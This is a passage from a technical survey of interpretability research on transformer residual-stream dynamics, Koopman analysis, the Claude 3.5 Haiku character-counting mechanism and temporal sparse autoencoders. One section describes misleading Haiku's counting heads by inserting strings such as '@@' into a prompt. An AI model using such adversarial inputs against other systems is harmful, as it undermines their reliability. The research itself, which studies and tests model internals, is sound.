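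A unit's values at one sublayer correlated strongly with its values at the next, above 0.8 even in the earliest layers and higher in later ones. Each sublayer adds its output to the vector already there, which produces continuity along any axis, though Fernando and Guitchounts found the correlation surprising because the residual stream has no preferred axes. If the addition is uncorrelated with the existing value and has a standard deviation three quarters as large, the correlation is 1/√(1 + 0.75²), or 0.8.

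Speed, measured as ‖hₗ₊₁ − hₗ‖, was roughly constant at first and rose most steeply in the last third of the model. The vectors also grew longer, and successive vectors pointed in increasingly similar directions. A step of 10 from a vector of length 100 is five times as fast as a step of 2 from a vector of length 10, but only half as large in proportion. The acceleration is therefore weak evidence that later layers do more.

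Fernando and Guitchounts plotted each unit's value against its rate of change across sublayers, and the average unit circled 10.74 times. With the layers in shuffled order, it circled about zero times. They liken the circles to unstable periodic orbits. But any value that rises and falls will circle in such a plot, because the point moves right when the rate of change is positive and left when it is negative. Even random noise circles if the rates of change are computed from the noise itself. The near-zero result for shuffled layers therefore suggests that the shuffle reordered pairs of values and rates that had already been computed, which makes the control too easy to beat.

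To trace the path of the whole vector through the model, Fernando and Guitchounts trained an autoencoder to compress each vector into two numbers. Separately, they ran PCA on the vectors from all passages and sublayers together. The autoencoder gave a curved path that straightened and took longer steps with depth. The PCA path was also similar from passage to passage. Pooling the layers probably favours this result, because the leading components can reflect a vector's depth in the model instead of the passage's content. Fernando and Guitchounts acknowledge that the low dimension may arise because ordinary Wikipedia text is simple to process, much as Gao and Ganguli argued for laboratory tasks.

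### Pushing the state off its path

The phrase "attractor-like" comes from a perturbation test. Fernando and Guitchounts laid a grid, typically of 10 by 10 points, over the plane of the first two principal components. They converted each point back into a full vector, replaced the model's state at a chosen layer with that vector, and plotted how the state moved over the next 12 sublayers. The input text was the line "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that."

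They describe the dynamics as attractor-like in the lower layers but report the best recovery at layers 7, 15 and 23. After a jump at layer 0, the path often ended far from the usual one, and jumps at layer 31 had an even more drastic effect.

The jump moves the state within the plane, but it also replaces the other 4,094 components with their average values, which deletes most of what distinguishes one passage from another. A model could return to the usual path in the plane without recovering any of that content. Fernando and Guitchounts say the jumps may not show how the model responds to subtler changes, and suggest adding noise or swapping in activity from another text.

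*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) added a vector to the residual stream and found that the cosine similarity between the disturbed and undisturbed states returned towards 1 in later layers. Some of this recovery is automatic when the states grow in magnitude. If a disturbance changes (1, 0) to (1, 1), the cosine similarity between them is 0.71. If later layers add (9, 0) to both, it rises to 0.995, although the difference between the two states is unchanged. The paper also found that the component along the added direction decayed exponentially. This is better evidence of recovery, but the disturbance could have rotated into other directions.

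Jaca and colleagues measured the full size of a small push in a different model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. It grew rapidly in the first few layers, stayed level through the middle layers and shrank only near the end. This doesn't fit the idea that lower layers generally pull the state back to its path, though the model and the kind of push both differed.

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, returned to the question with exact derivatives. They computed each layer's Jacobian, the matrix that describes its response to a tiny push, in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. They then multiplied the matrices to follow a push through the whole stack. The singular values σᵢ of the product are its gains along perpendicular directions, and the effective rank

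exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), with pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σσⱼ²

is a soft count of the directions with large gains. In Llama it was about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for the whole stack. For the whole stack of OLMo it was about 326 before training and 42 afterwards, so the narrowing is mostly learned. The calculation kept at most 512 directions, which may have lowered the untrained figure.

Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that only about seven of Llama's 4,096 input directions survive to the end, and that this limits how many features one forward pass can carry. The effective rank can't support that conclusion, because a map that amplifies one direction tenfold and leaves twenty others unchanged has an effective rank of 2.6 but transmits all twenty-one.

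The experiment on the cause is more informative. The two toy layers above could amplify a push despite having zero eigenvalues because their matrices are non-normal (they have no full set of perpendicular eigenvectors). Removing the non-normal part of every Llama Jacobian, while keeping its eigenvalues, raised the effective rank of the whole stack from 7.1 to 45.4. The same change barely affected untrained OLMo. The experiment altered only the linear approximation, so it doesn't show what would happen to the model's text.

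Another of their results should be compared with a random-matrix baseline. About 98% of the eigenvalues came in complex pairs, which they interpret as rotation at every depth. A large random real matrix has only about √(2n/π) real eigenvalues, or 51 when n is 4,096, so nearly 99% of its eigenvalues are complex too. The Jacobians also treat each token as if it were alone in the context, so they leave out attention to other tokens, which carries information from the rest of the text to the last token.

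### One linear map per topic

Kayal and Dashti (2026), in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, wanted to know whether a model processes different topics in different ways. The Koopman approach looks for functions of the state that change linearly even when the state itself doesn't. Under the rule x → x², for example, ln x simply doubles at each step. In practice, dynamic mode decomposition (DMD) estimates a matrix A from pairs of successive states by minimising

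Σ ‖hₗ₊₁ − Ahₗ‖²

Kayal and Dashti applied it to the plain state vectors. A version with nonlinear functions predicted less accurately, with a relative error of 0.64 at best, compared with 0.190 for the plain vectors.

They took 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, and fitted one rank-100 matrix per subject. They used the same matrix at every layer, as if each layer applied the same rule. In their main model, Qwen2.5-3B, the matrices explained about 99% of the variance at each step in the middle of the network, 73% at the last step and none at the first.

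Kayal and Dashti's 99% is one minus the squared relative error, so if a layer changes the state by 10%, predicting no change also scores 99%. Their comparison of DMD with this no-change baseline is more useful. On five subjects, the baseline had an average error of 0.245, and DMD reduced this by about 22%. The linear map therefore captures some of the change between layers, but much of its accuracy comes from the state changing little from one layer to the next.

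Kayal and Dashti call the eigenvectors of A modes, and they used the space spanned by a subject's 50 strongest modes as its fingerprint. Fingerprints from two halves of a subject's questions matched 97% of the time, compared with 2% by chance. A subject's nearest neighbour was in the same broad category, such as humanities, 72% of the time, compared with 24% by chance. Results were similar in seven models. Computer security and econometrics both had machine learning among their nearest neighbours, which they suggest may reflect a shared kind of quantitative reasoning.

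Two topics can have different fingerprints even when the layers apply the same rule to both. Suppose every layer multiplies the state by 0.9, and one topic's states lie along the x-axis while another's lie along the y-axis. DMD finds the mode (1, 0) for the first topic and (0, 1) for the second, so the fingerprints are as far apart as possible. Kayal and Dashti concede that averaging a topic's states, or running PCA on them, might reproduce the groupings. They did not test this or intervene on the modes, so their evidence doesn't distinguish how a model processes a topic from where the topic's states lie.

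### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Giving a classifier position, movement, or both can separate the two more directly. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) starts from an earlier detector that uses only the displacements hₗ₊₁ − hₗ, over all tokens and layers. Subtraction removes much of the information about wording that stays constant between layers and could mislead a classifier, but it also removes the starting position. On the ARC-Challenge science questions, an ordinary linear probe on one layer picked the right answer 68.6% of the time, compared with 62.2% for the displacement detector.

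The new detector adds two kinds of partial information about position, both taken from six middle-to-late layers of the model. The first is which of 128 learned regions the answer's final state falls in. The second is the directions of the answer's states, without their lengths. A small network combines both with the displacements to score each supplied answer.

Using Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers trained the detector on ARC-Challenge and tested it on seven other benchmarks. It chose correctly 75.2% of the time on those seven, compared with 63.2% for displacements alone and 64.1% for the probe. Making the displacement reader four times larger did not close the gap. Position therefore carries information about correctness that this reader could not extract from displacements.

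On three tests in which the wrong answers contain a small factual error, the detector did worse than simply choosing the answer to which Llama assigned the highest probability. The detector scored 51.9%, 58.2% and 69.5%, compared with 57.9%, 72.3% and 74.6% for Llama's probabilities. The detector did better by about 18 points on the reasoning benchmarks, and slightly better on a test of claims against evidence.

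"Reasoning errors" here means wrong multiple-choice answers. The model reads each answer but doesn't generate it. The detector can only rank the answers, which the researchers list as a limitation, and an auditor would usually have a single answer with no correct alternative to compare it with. Like Langdon and Engel's motion decoder, the detector may also be picking up information that the model doesn't use.

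### Chaos in generated reasoning

Jaca and colleagues tested whether long chains of reasoning are chaotic, treating each token as a time step. In a chaotic system, two states that start almost identical move apart but stay within bounds, and the gap between them grows roughly as d₀e^λt, where d₀ is the initial gap and λ is positive. They made tiny changes to the vectors representing a prompt, then had the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model generate text by always choosing the most likely next token, which removed randomness from the output.

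In about 90% of pairs, both runs at first produced the same tokens, and the distance between their hidden states sometimes shrank. Then one token differed and the distance jumped. Exponential curves generally fitted poorly, so Jaca and colleagues mainly relied on the number of tokens before the first difference.

A threshold would produce such jumps. If the two leading candidate tokens score 5.001 and 5.000, a change of 0.002 in their difference can reverse the choice, and the two runs then continue from different texts. If no choice is that close, the same change may never affect the text. Jaca and colleagues interpret the jumps as the way sensitivity appears in a system with discrete tokens. They caution that growth rates and fractal dimensions are useful here for comparison, not as precise properties of the model.

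Their causal test limited attention to the last w tokens. With w = 1 the runs never diverged, and with very small windows they diverged almost at once. With intermediate windows the altered prompt left the window before it could change a token, and with large windows the runs diverged again, but later. The test confirms that attention carries the disturbance forward, but this was expected whether or not the system is chaotic, because attention is the only route between token positions.

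The finding still matters to an auditor who compares two runs of the same prompt. Once the runs produce different tokens, a difference in their hidden states may reflect only the different text. Small numerical differences between computers could be enough to make the tokens differ.

### Which content moved

Ugail and Howard (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, reduced activity across tokens to a single number. They recorded 128 units of GPT-2-medium while it wrote 256 tokens, then averaged a score for long-range correlation over time with a score for how much the units' synchrony varied. With 15 trials per condition, the result was higher for prompts that asked for structured reasoning than for prompts that asked for repetition, for very random sampling, or for the same reasoning prompts given to a damaged model. The repetition and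 random conditions also used different sampling temperatures, so the score may partly reflect how random the text was. Ugail and Howard describe it as a relative index for comparing these conditions.

Such a score can't show what the model is representing, and neither can speed or effective rank. Rotating the state space with a matrix R leaves speed unchanged, because ‖Rhₗ₊₁ − Rhₗ‖ = ‖hₗ₊₁ − hₗ‖. A movement of 3 units along a direction for French therefore has the same speed as a movement of 3 units along a direction for deception.

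Methods that fit labelled examples can classify a whole text. *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* (2026), for instance, fits one Koopman matrix to accurate answers and another to hallucinated ones, then runs each new answer through both. The method can flag an answer as probably false, but it doesn't identify the false claim.

Koopman modes are at least specific directions, so researchers could test what they do by removing them. If a model uses the same computation for machine learning and econometrics, removing the modes shared by both subjects should harm its answers in them more than its answers in history. It should also harm those answers more than removing the same number of principal components would.

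## How Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from Anthropic, counts the characters since the last line break. A program can compute this count from any text, so the researchers could tell which content changed the model's state.

### The task

Source code, old emails and court rulings often have a fixed line width. A language model that predicts such text has to break the line when the next word won't fit. Its input is only a sequence of token numbers, which doesn't include the number of characters in each token or the position of the margin.

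One test prompt has lines of at most 50 characters. Its last line ends with "also called" and is 42 characters long. Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should produce a newline. In a second version, the missing word is "tin", which fits because it would bring the line to 46. The right choice depends on the current character count, the line width, and the length of a word the model has not yet written.

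Gurnee and colleagues also took ordinary prose, removed its newlines, and wrapped it again at 28 widths from 15 to 150 characters. Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability by the third line.

### From ten latents to a curve

The researchers used a crosscoder with 10 million latents. A crosscoder is related to an SAE but can cover several layers at once. They traced which latents excited or inhibited one another on the "aluminum" prompt. Two latents active on "called" seemed to respond to position in the line, one from roughly 35 to 55 characters and the other from roughly 45 to 65.

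To find more such latents, the team averaged every latent's activity at each character count. The average activity of ten latents varied smoothly and strongly with the count. The ranges of counts over which they were active overlapped, so about two were active at most counts, and the ranges were wider at higher counts. Place cells in animal brains behave similarly, each responding when the animal is in one part of its surroundings.

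As one latent fades and the next rises, their sum moves gradually from one dictionary direction to the other. Gurnee and colleagues therefore suspected that the latents were pieces of a continuous curve. They averaged the residual stream after layer 2 over all tokens with the same count and ran PCA on the resulting 150 vectors. Six components explained 95% of the variance. The averages formed a twisting curve that looked like a helix in the first three components. A reconstruction from the ten latents alone followed the curve closely, with slight kinks near each latent's direction. The state moves along this curve as a line fills up, and it returns to the start after a newline.

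The 95% figure applies to averages, and single tokens are noisier. Classifiers trained to read the character count from one token had a typical error of 5 characters, more than the 4 taken up by a space and the word "tin".

### Why the curve bends

A linear regression on the state after layer 1 predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, but this does not establish that the model stores the count along one direction. On a straight line, 150 counts must either be very close together or span a huge range of vector lengths. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would use 150 dimensions. A curve that bends through a few dimensions keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable without making any vector very long.

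This compromise produces a pattern that Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. Suppose each count has an angle θ on a circle, and five numbers represent it:

v(θ) = (1, √2 cos θ, √2 sin θ, √2 cos 2θ, √2 sin 2θ) / √5

The dot product of two such vectors depends only on the angle Δ between them:

v(θ) · v(θ + Δ) = (1 + 2 cos Δ + 2 cos 2Δ) / 5

The similarity is 1 when Δ is zero, falls to about −0.25 at 108 degrees, and rises to 0.2 at 180 degrees. Ideally, distant counts would have zero similarity. This ringing is interference between values of one variable, and the researchers found it in Haiku's averages, probes and latents. Haiku's actual curve is less regular than this one because its latents cover wider ranges at higher counts.

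With the five-number code, one matrix can shift every count by the same amount. For example, rotating the cosine and sine of θ by 10 degrees, and those of 2θ by 20 degrees, turns v(θ) into v(θ + 10°) for any θ. If the counts lay on a straight line through the origin, a matrix could only rescale them or flip their sign.

### From the count to the newline

Haiku computes its count anew at each token by attending to earlier tokens, whereas the sentiment classifiers carried a running total from word to word. Each attention layer contains several heads, and each head determines which tokens to read from and what information to copy. The important heads in the first layer attend to the last newline for the first few tokens of a line and then spread their attention over recent tokens. This pattern provides a rough token count, and each head converts it to characters at about four per token, with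 a correction for unusually long or short tokens. Each head's output lies almost on a straight line, but the sum of the outputs is curved. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

Newline tokens also encode the length of the line they ended, on a separate curve. To compare that length with the current character count, an attention head multiplies the current token's state by one matrix to get a query and an earlier token's state by another to get a key. The larger the dot product of the query and key, the more the head attends to the earlier token.

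The directions for character count and line width are only weakly aligned at first, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After they pass through the matrices of what the team calls a boundary head, the similarity reaches nearly 1. It peaks where the count is slightly below the width, so the head attends strongly to the previous newline when the current line is nearly full. For a random head in the same layer, the similarities showed almost no such structure.

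A simplified version puts character count i at i degrees on a circle and line width k at k degrees. If the attention head rotates the count by 5 degrees, the dot product is cos(k − i − 5), which peaks when 5 characters remain, whether the width is 50 or 120. If i and k were multiplied as plain numbers, their product would keep growing along the line, with no peak near the margin.

A single boundary head's output is similar with 5 and with 17 characters remaining, so one head is not enough to determine how many remain. Haiku has several boundary heads, usually in sets of about three, with different offsets. Their summed outputs form a curve that spaces the possible numbers of characters remaining evenly, and two dimensions capture 92% of its variance.

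The model starts using the next word's length about 90% of the way through its layers. There, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next token lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. In the test prompt, 8 characters remain. With its space, "aluminum" needs 9, which is one too many, while "tin" needs 4 and leaves 4 to spare. Gurnee and colleagues fitted such a boundary to averages in three dimensions and tested it on real text. It had an AUC of 0.91, meaning it would rank a random newline position above a random non-newline position 91% of the time. The team acknowledges that this can't be the whole mechanism, since it doesn't explain words made of several tokens.

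### Removing and replacing the count

To test whether Haiku uses the curve, the researchers set the leading components of the count averages to zero in one early layer. The model's loss rose substantially only when the correct next token was a newline. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. A subspace found by PCA could also hold unrelated features in superposition, but the team thinks this is less likely here because the count is active on so many tokens.

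A more precise test replaced the count in the "aluminum" prompt:

h′ = h − μ₄₂ + μ_c

Here μ₄₂ is the average state at 42 characters and μ_c is the average at some other count c. The researchers made this change at the last two tokens in three adjacent early layers. Changing only the six dimensions of the count subspace altered whether Haiku broke the line. A similar replacement in the two-dimensional subspace for characters remaining also controlled line breaks.

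Knowing the mechanism, the team also found a way to mislead the model with text alone. Some counting heads attend to the string "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes. Inserting it into the prompt drew their attention away from the newline and disrupted the model's prediction of a newline, which had a probability of 0.79. The team tried 180 two-character strings, and most had moderate effects and left the newline as the top prediction. Most of the few that strongly disrupted the prediction were code or delimiters.

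### What each description adds

Gurnee and colleagues first tried to understand the task with probes and patching alone, but made little progress. They trained probes on quantities that Haiku doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of token position and line width, and they didn't expect the width to appear only on newline tokens. They learned from the latents which quantities to look for and where.

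PCA on all activations would probably not have done this, because subject matter and grammar also affect the activations. Suppose the count contributes a variance of 1 along its direction, while unrelated content contributes 10 along each of many others. PCA then ranks the unrelated directions first. Averaging 1,000 independent tokens at each count reduces the unrelated variance to 0.01 along each direction, so PCA on the averages ranks the count's direction first. This averaging requires knowing the count for every token.

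The latents were also hard to interpret. Dozens seemed vaguely related to newlines, and their roles became clear only on synthetic text with known character counts. Some had split further. For example, three latents covered about the same part of the line, but one responded at every line width, another mainly on wide lines, and the third mainly near the margin. Still, dictionaries of three sizes divided the count into similar ranges, so the ten ranges are not specific to one dictionary.

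The curve makes the comparison between count and width much simpler. With ten latents for each, describing a boundary head would take a table of 100 interactions, and each further head would take another table. On the curves, each head performs a rotation with its own offset. This view led the researchers to correctly predict that they would find more boundary heads after the first. They call the added complexity of working with the separate latents a "complexity tax".

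Nearly every step after the first latents were found used the known variable, including the choice of the ten latents, the averages behind the curve, the probes and the replacement test. Gurnee and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof more than a general recipe. A program can label every token with its character count, which isn't possible for a variable such as how far a model trusts the user.

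### The same geometry in other models

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay et al., 2026) reports a similar helix in Llama-3.1-8B, where three components held 96.8% of the variance among the average activations for each character count. Removing those three directions sharply increased the line-breaking error, but removing three random ones did not. Training the model to bring its count representation closer to an ideal helix, without training on its output, reduced the average error from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. Copying only the improved helix coordinates into the original model reduced the error only to 12.9. The helix therefore matters for the task, but noise in its three coordinates explains little of the model's error.

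The pattern does not extend to every ordered quantity. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) tested bracket depth, indentation, table position and number size in three open models. For bracket depth, one component accounted for over 90% of the variance among the averages. In one model, though, depths 2 to 10 had nearly identical directions and depth 0 stood apart, so the component may mostly separate "no brackets" from "some brackets". Number size did not form an orderly curve, although probes could partly decode it.

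Automatic labelling may not help much in finding such families. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports latents with hill-shaped responses to position, but automatically written descriptions of these latents often missed their role in counting.

### Finding curves without the variable

Researchers can use a known mechanism to find new uses of the variable it computes. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, found three attention heads in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that align a position curve with a target-length curve, much as Haiku's boundary heads do. They identified the heads on prompts that asked for a sentence of a given length, then used the heads' output to search unlabelled text. The heads were also active when the model formatted text tables and predicted where quoted tweets end.

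Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for unknown variables by grouping latents. Similar dictionary directions are a poor guide, because latents that cover different parts of one curve can point in quite different directions. They used the pattern of which latents are active together instead. Each latent i gets a value sᵢ of +1 when it is active and −1 when it isn't, and an Ising model, borrowed from physics, describes the combinations:

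p(s) ∝ exp(Σᵢ<ⱼ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σᵢ hᵢsᵢ)

The term hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active, and the coupling Jᵢⱼ describes the direct link between two latents. With only two latents, the coupling is

J = ¼ ln(p₊₊ p₋₋ / (p₊₋ p₋₊))

where p₊₊ is the share of tokens on which both are active, and so on. Suppose each latent is active on 10% of tokens. If they are independent, they coincide on 1% of tokens and J is zero. If they coincide on 5%, J is about 0.71, and if they coincide on only 0.1%, it is about −0.63. Fitting all the latents together also discounts indirect links, such as two latents that coincide only because both accompany a third.

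Latents can fall in the same group if they are strongly coupled, whether the coupling is positive or negative. Latents that jointly span a curve's subspace tend to be active together, while those that cover separate stretches of the curve are not active at the same time. Haiku's character-count latents would probably have both kinds of coupling, positive between latents for neighbouring ranges of counts and negative between latents for distant ranges.

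Bhalla and colleagues applied this to an SAE trained on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. Without labels, the method found groups for temperature, colours and political bias, as well as one they had not been looking for, which tracked uncertainty and measurement error in scientific text. They had tested several known curves by moving the model's state along them, and the output changed smoothly, but they present the uncertainty group as a hypothesis.

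They also call grouping after training unreliable, because many latents respond to more than one thing. They compared grouping measures on only nine latents from three known curves, and found that simple co-activation rates separated the curves about as clearly as the Ising couplings did. The extra modelling may therefore not always be necessary.

Curves can also appear in the latents' activity alone. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) ran PCA on the activations of small sets of latents, ignoring their dictionary directions, and still found geometric structure for months and colours. But the analysis began with latents already identified as related to months or colours, so it does not show how to choose the set.

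Another approach builds the groups into the dictionary. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) replaces each single direction with a small subspace whose dimension is learned during training. For month names, the method selected 8 subspaces, compared with 77 latents from an ordinary SAE. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) also learns multidimensional latents, but choosing which curves to show took about an hour of filtering, partly by eye. One of the first four latents in its unfiltered sample was a single direction that responded mostly to the word "if".

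## Dictionaries trained one token at a time, and two that use context

Gurnee and colleagues used latents to find the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, then did most of their analysis on the curve. An analyst who doesn't know the variable may have to follow the latents' values from token to token instead. If an SAE turns the activation hₜ at token t into a code zₜ, the codes trace a trajectory in a latent space with one axis per latent. Many of these axes have labels, which principal components lack. But the trajectory is only useful if its movements reflect changes in the model's state rather than the way the dictionary divides that state. Standard SAE training doesn't ensure this, because it treats every token as a separate example.

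### The assumption in an additive penalty

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, restate SAE training as a problem in Bayesian statistics. Over T tokens, the training loss is

Σₜ ‖hₜ − Dzₜ‖² + λ Σₜ R(zₜ)

where the columns of D are the dictionary directions and R is the sparsity penalty, such as the sum of the entries of zₜ. Minimising this loss amounts to finding the most probable codes, if the reconstruction error is the negative logarithm of the likelihood and the penalty is that of the prior (the probability of the codes before anyone has seen the activations). The prior is then

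P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ exp(−λ Σₜ R(zₜ)) = Πₜ exp(−λR(zₜ))

Because the loss is a sum over tokens, the corresponding prior is a product over tokens, which makes the latents at different tokens independent. Under this prior, a latent for French text is no more likely to be active at one token if it was active at the token before. The factors also all have the same form, so the expected number of active latents is the same at the start of a text as at the end.

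TopK SAEs have no penalty, but their requirement that every token have exactly K active latents can also be written as a sum over tokens, Σₜ (‖zₜ‖₀ − K)² = 0, where ‖zₜ‖₀ is the number of nonzero entries in zₜ. BatchTopK SAEs fix only the average number of active latents over a batch, and Lubana and colleagues treat that condition the same way.

Shuffling the tokens doesn't change the loss, so a latent active on ten neighbouring tokens incurs the same penalty as one active on ten scattered tokens.

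The argument identifies information that training ignores, but it does not show that the trained latents behave independently, because the data can override the prior. If every activation in a French passage contains the direction for French, the latent for French will stay active throughout. The assumption of equal sparsity is also stricter for a TopK SAE, which can't use an extra latent on a complicated token, than for a ReLU or BatchTopK SAE, which can if the extra latent reduces the error enough.

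### How real activations differ

Lubana and colleagues compared these assumptions with activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on the Pile, a large collection of mixed text. At each position, they took the activations from many texts, scaled them to length 1, and computed

d = 1 / average of (h · h′)²

over pairs of different texts. They call d an intrinsic dimension, but it is a participation ratio, calculated without subtracting the mean. It leaves out each text's product with itself, as Chun and colleagues' correction does. The value rose steadily with position, whereas it was nearly constant after they shuffled the positions within each text.

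They conclude that later activations contain more concepts and therefore need more latents. This doesn't follow from d alone, because d compares different texts. Suppose each text has one active feature, drawn from k equally common, perpendicular features. Two texts share a feature with probability 1/k, so the average squared dot product is 1/k and d equals k, even though one latent is enough to represent any activation. Texts that begin alike and then diverge in subject would raise d in the same way.

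The evidence against independence is stronger. The similarity between activations 5 to 20 tokens apart depended on their position in the text. The researchers also projected each activation onto the space spanned by earlier activations from the same text, and 500 earlier tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, 500 random directions would account for about 22%. However, the projection's weights are fitted to the current activation, so the 80% figure does not measure how well earlier activations could predict it.

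### When a smooth path becomes a jump

A second proposition in the paper applies directly to trajectories. Suppose the activations near some point fill an m-dimensional surface, and the SAE can use only K latents at a time, where K is smaller than m. Any fixed set of K latents can reach only a flat K-dimensional region, so it can't reconstruct the whole neighbourhood. An SAE with low error must therefore use different sets of latents for nearby activations.

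Suppose a dictionary in a plane has the directions (1, 0), (0.71, 0.71) and (0, 1), and allows only one active latent at a time. A state of length 1 turns steadily from (1, 0) towards (0, 1). For the first 22.5 degrees, only the first latent is active, and its value falls slightly, from 1 to 0.92. The second latent then replaces it, and the code changes from (0.92, 0, 0) to (0, 0.92, 0), a jump of 1.31 in latent space, although the state has hardly moved. The same happens at 67.5 degrees, when the third latent replaces the second.

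A plot of this trajectory would show three long stretches of little change, separated by two sudden jumps, although the state turns at a steady rate. Encoders that switch latents on at a threshold or keep only the largest can produce such jumps, while a plain ReLU encoder shifts gradually from one latent to the next, as happened with the latents that tiled Haiku's counting curve. Most SAEs allow more than one active latent per token, but the limit can still be tight. Mabrok's estimates of intrinsic dimension, which are probably too low, peaked at about 20, and a common setting is 20 active latents per token.

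### Separating what the context explains

Lubana and colleagues' remedy, temporal feature analysis, changes what the dictionary has to encode sparsely. It divides each activation into a part that the context explains and a part that is new:

hₜ ≈ Dz_pred,t + Dz_new,t

To find the predictable part, a small attention layer compares the current activation with all earlier ones and takes a weighted average of their codes. An ordinary SAE encoder with a TopK or BatchTopK rule then encodes what remains, hₜ − Dz_pred,t. The training loss is

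(1/T) Σₜ ‖hₜ − D(z_pred,t + z_new,t)‖² + λR(z_new,t)

Only the new part has to be sparse, so a feature that persists through a paragraph no longer counts toward the sparsity limit at every token. The method still assumes that the new parts are independent over time, which the researchers acknowledge may be false.

Suppose the state is (3, 0) for three tokens and then (3, 1). If the attention layer weights the earlier tokens equally, the predictable part of the fourth state is (3, 0), and the new part is (0, 1), which needs one latent. If the state stays at (3, 1), the predictable part of the fifth state is (3, 0.25), and the new part shrinks to (0, 0.75). If all the attention were on the fourth token, the new part of the fifth state would be zero. A lasting change appears in the new part when it begins and then moves into the predictable part. An auditor who watched only the sparse latents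 could see when a model adopted a goal but could not tell whether the model still had it.

The researchers trained the method and three kinds of ordinary SAE on a billion activations from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. The new method reconstructed activations about as well as the best ordinary SAE. Both explained 79% of the variance on web text and 75% on code, and the new method explained one percentage point more on stories. A version with only the predictable part explained 40% on web text.

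On web text, the predictable part made up about 80% of the reconstruction's length but explained only 17% of the variance, while the new part explained 66%. One would expect this if the predictable part is large and steady and the new part contains most of the change between tokens. The two parts also used largely separate parts of the dictionary, although training did not require this.

The codes for the predictable part of a text also had a lower effective rank, about 20 to 30, than those for the new part, about 400. The predictable part has no limit on active latents and can use about 2,000 of them, so individual latents do little to help interpret it. The predictable part is a low-dimensional trajectory without labels, much like the state of a recurrent network. Lubana and colleagues make this connection themselves, citing Mante and colleagues' network and the sentiment classifiers as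 models for viewing features as low-dimensional shapes that change over time.

### Testing the slow part

The team tested whether the predictable part follows the content of a text by using GPT-5 to write 50 stories with abrupt changes of event and to label the events. In the predictable part, tokens from the same event had much more similar codes than tokens from different events. In ordinary SAEs and in the new part, tokens had codes with low similarity both within and between events, and clustering grouped the codes mainly by word.

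The team also separated the activations into slow and fast components and measured how similar each was to the codes, on a scale from 0 to 1. The predictable part scored 0.75 for the slow component and 0.18 for the fast one, and the new part's scores were almost exactly the reverse. Ordinary SAEs scored about 0.35 for the slow component and 0.54 for the fast one.

In chat transcripts, a two-dimensional map of the predictable part separated the user's tokens from the assistant's, and a single conversation followed a fairly direct path. The path scored about 2 on a measure of how much it winds, compared with 25 to 30 for the other codes. The dictionary came from the base model, but the result held for transcripts run through the chat version.

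A weighted average of past tokens tends to change slowly whatever the model is doing, so the method partly explains the smooth paths. It doesn't fully explain them, because the version with only the predictable part gave more winding paths. There is a similar doubt about a test on sentences like "The old man the boat", in which "man" turns out to be a verb. The predictable codes related the parts of the sentence in the same way whether or not the sentence was ambiguous. The paper attributes this to how the model handles the ambiguity, but a code too smooth to reflect the difference would give the same result.

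Changing the model's state is a better test. The researchers placed nine words on a 3 × 3 grid and gave Gemma a random walk of 500 tokens between neighbouring words. The grid existed only in the prompt, so the model had to infer it. PCA on the predictable codes showed the grid clearly, while ordinary SAE codes showed it only partly. The researchers then replaced the last word's code with that of another word on the grid. Replacing the predictable part changed the model's next-word predictions as expected for four of the nine words. Replacing the new part also worked for two of those four, while ordinary SAEs had essentially no success. These results are some evidence that the model uses these directions.

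Training can fail because the two parts compete to account for the same activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, the new part often suddenly became dominant and the predictable part went unused, until the researchers replaced TopK with BatchTopK. At a layer about 81% of the way through Llama, the new part again dominated. The researchers suggest that deeper layers may discard context that isn't needed for the next token, in which case ordinary SAEs would suit those layers better. Their Llama comparison used SAEs that had not finished training, so it indicates only whether the broad pattern recurs. Encoding a single token with this method also requires every earlier activation in the text.

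### Keeping a group of latents steady

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, use context only during training. They divide the dictionary into high-level latents, 20% of the total in most experiments, and low-level latents. The high-level group should capture what a passage is about, which changes slowly, and the other group should capture what is specific to a word. The loss is

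‖h − ĥ_high‖² + ‖h − ĥ_all‖² + αL_contrast

where ĥ_high is the reconstruction from the high-level latents alone and ĥ_all uses the whole dictionary. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the high-level latents have to do as much as they can by themselves, and the low-level latents correct what is left.

The last term makes the high-level latents steady. Each training batch contains N pairs of neighbouring tokens, usually from different texts. Let sᵢⱼ be the cosine similarity between the high-level code of the later token in pair i and that of the earlier token in pair j. Then

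L_contrast = −(1/N) Σᵢ ln [exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ)] − (1/N) Σⱼ ln [exp(sⱼⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢⱼ)]

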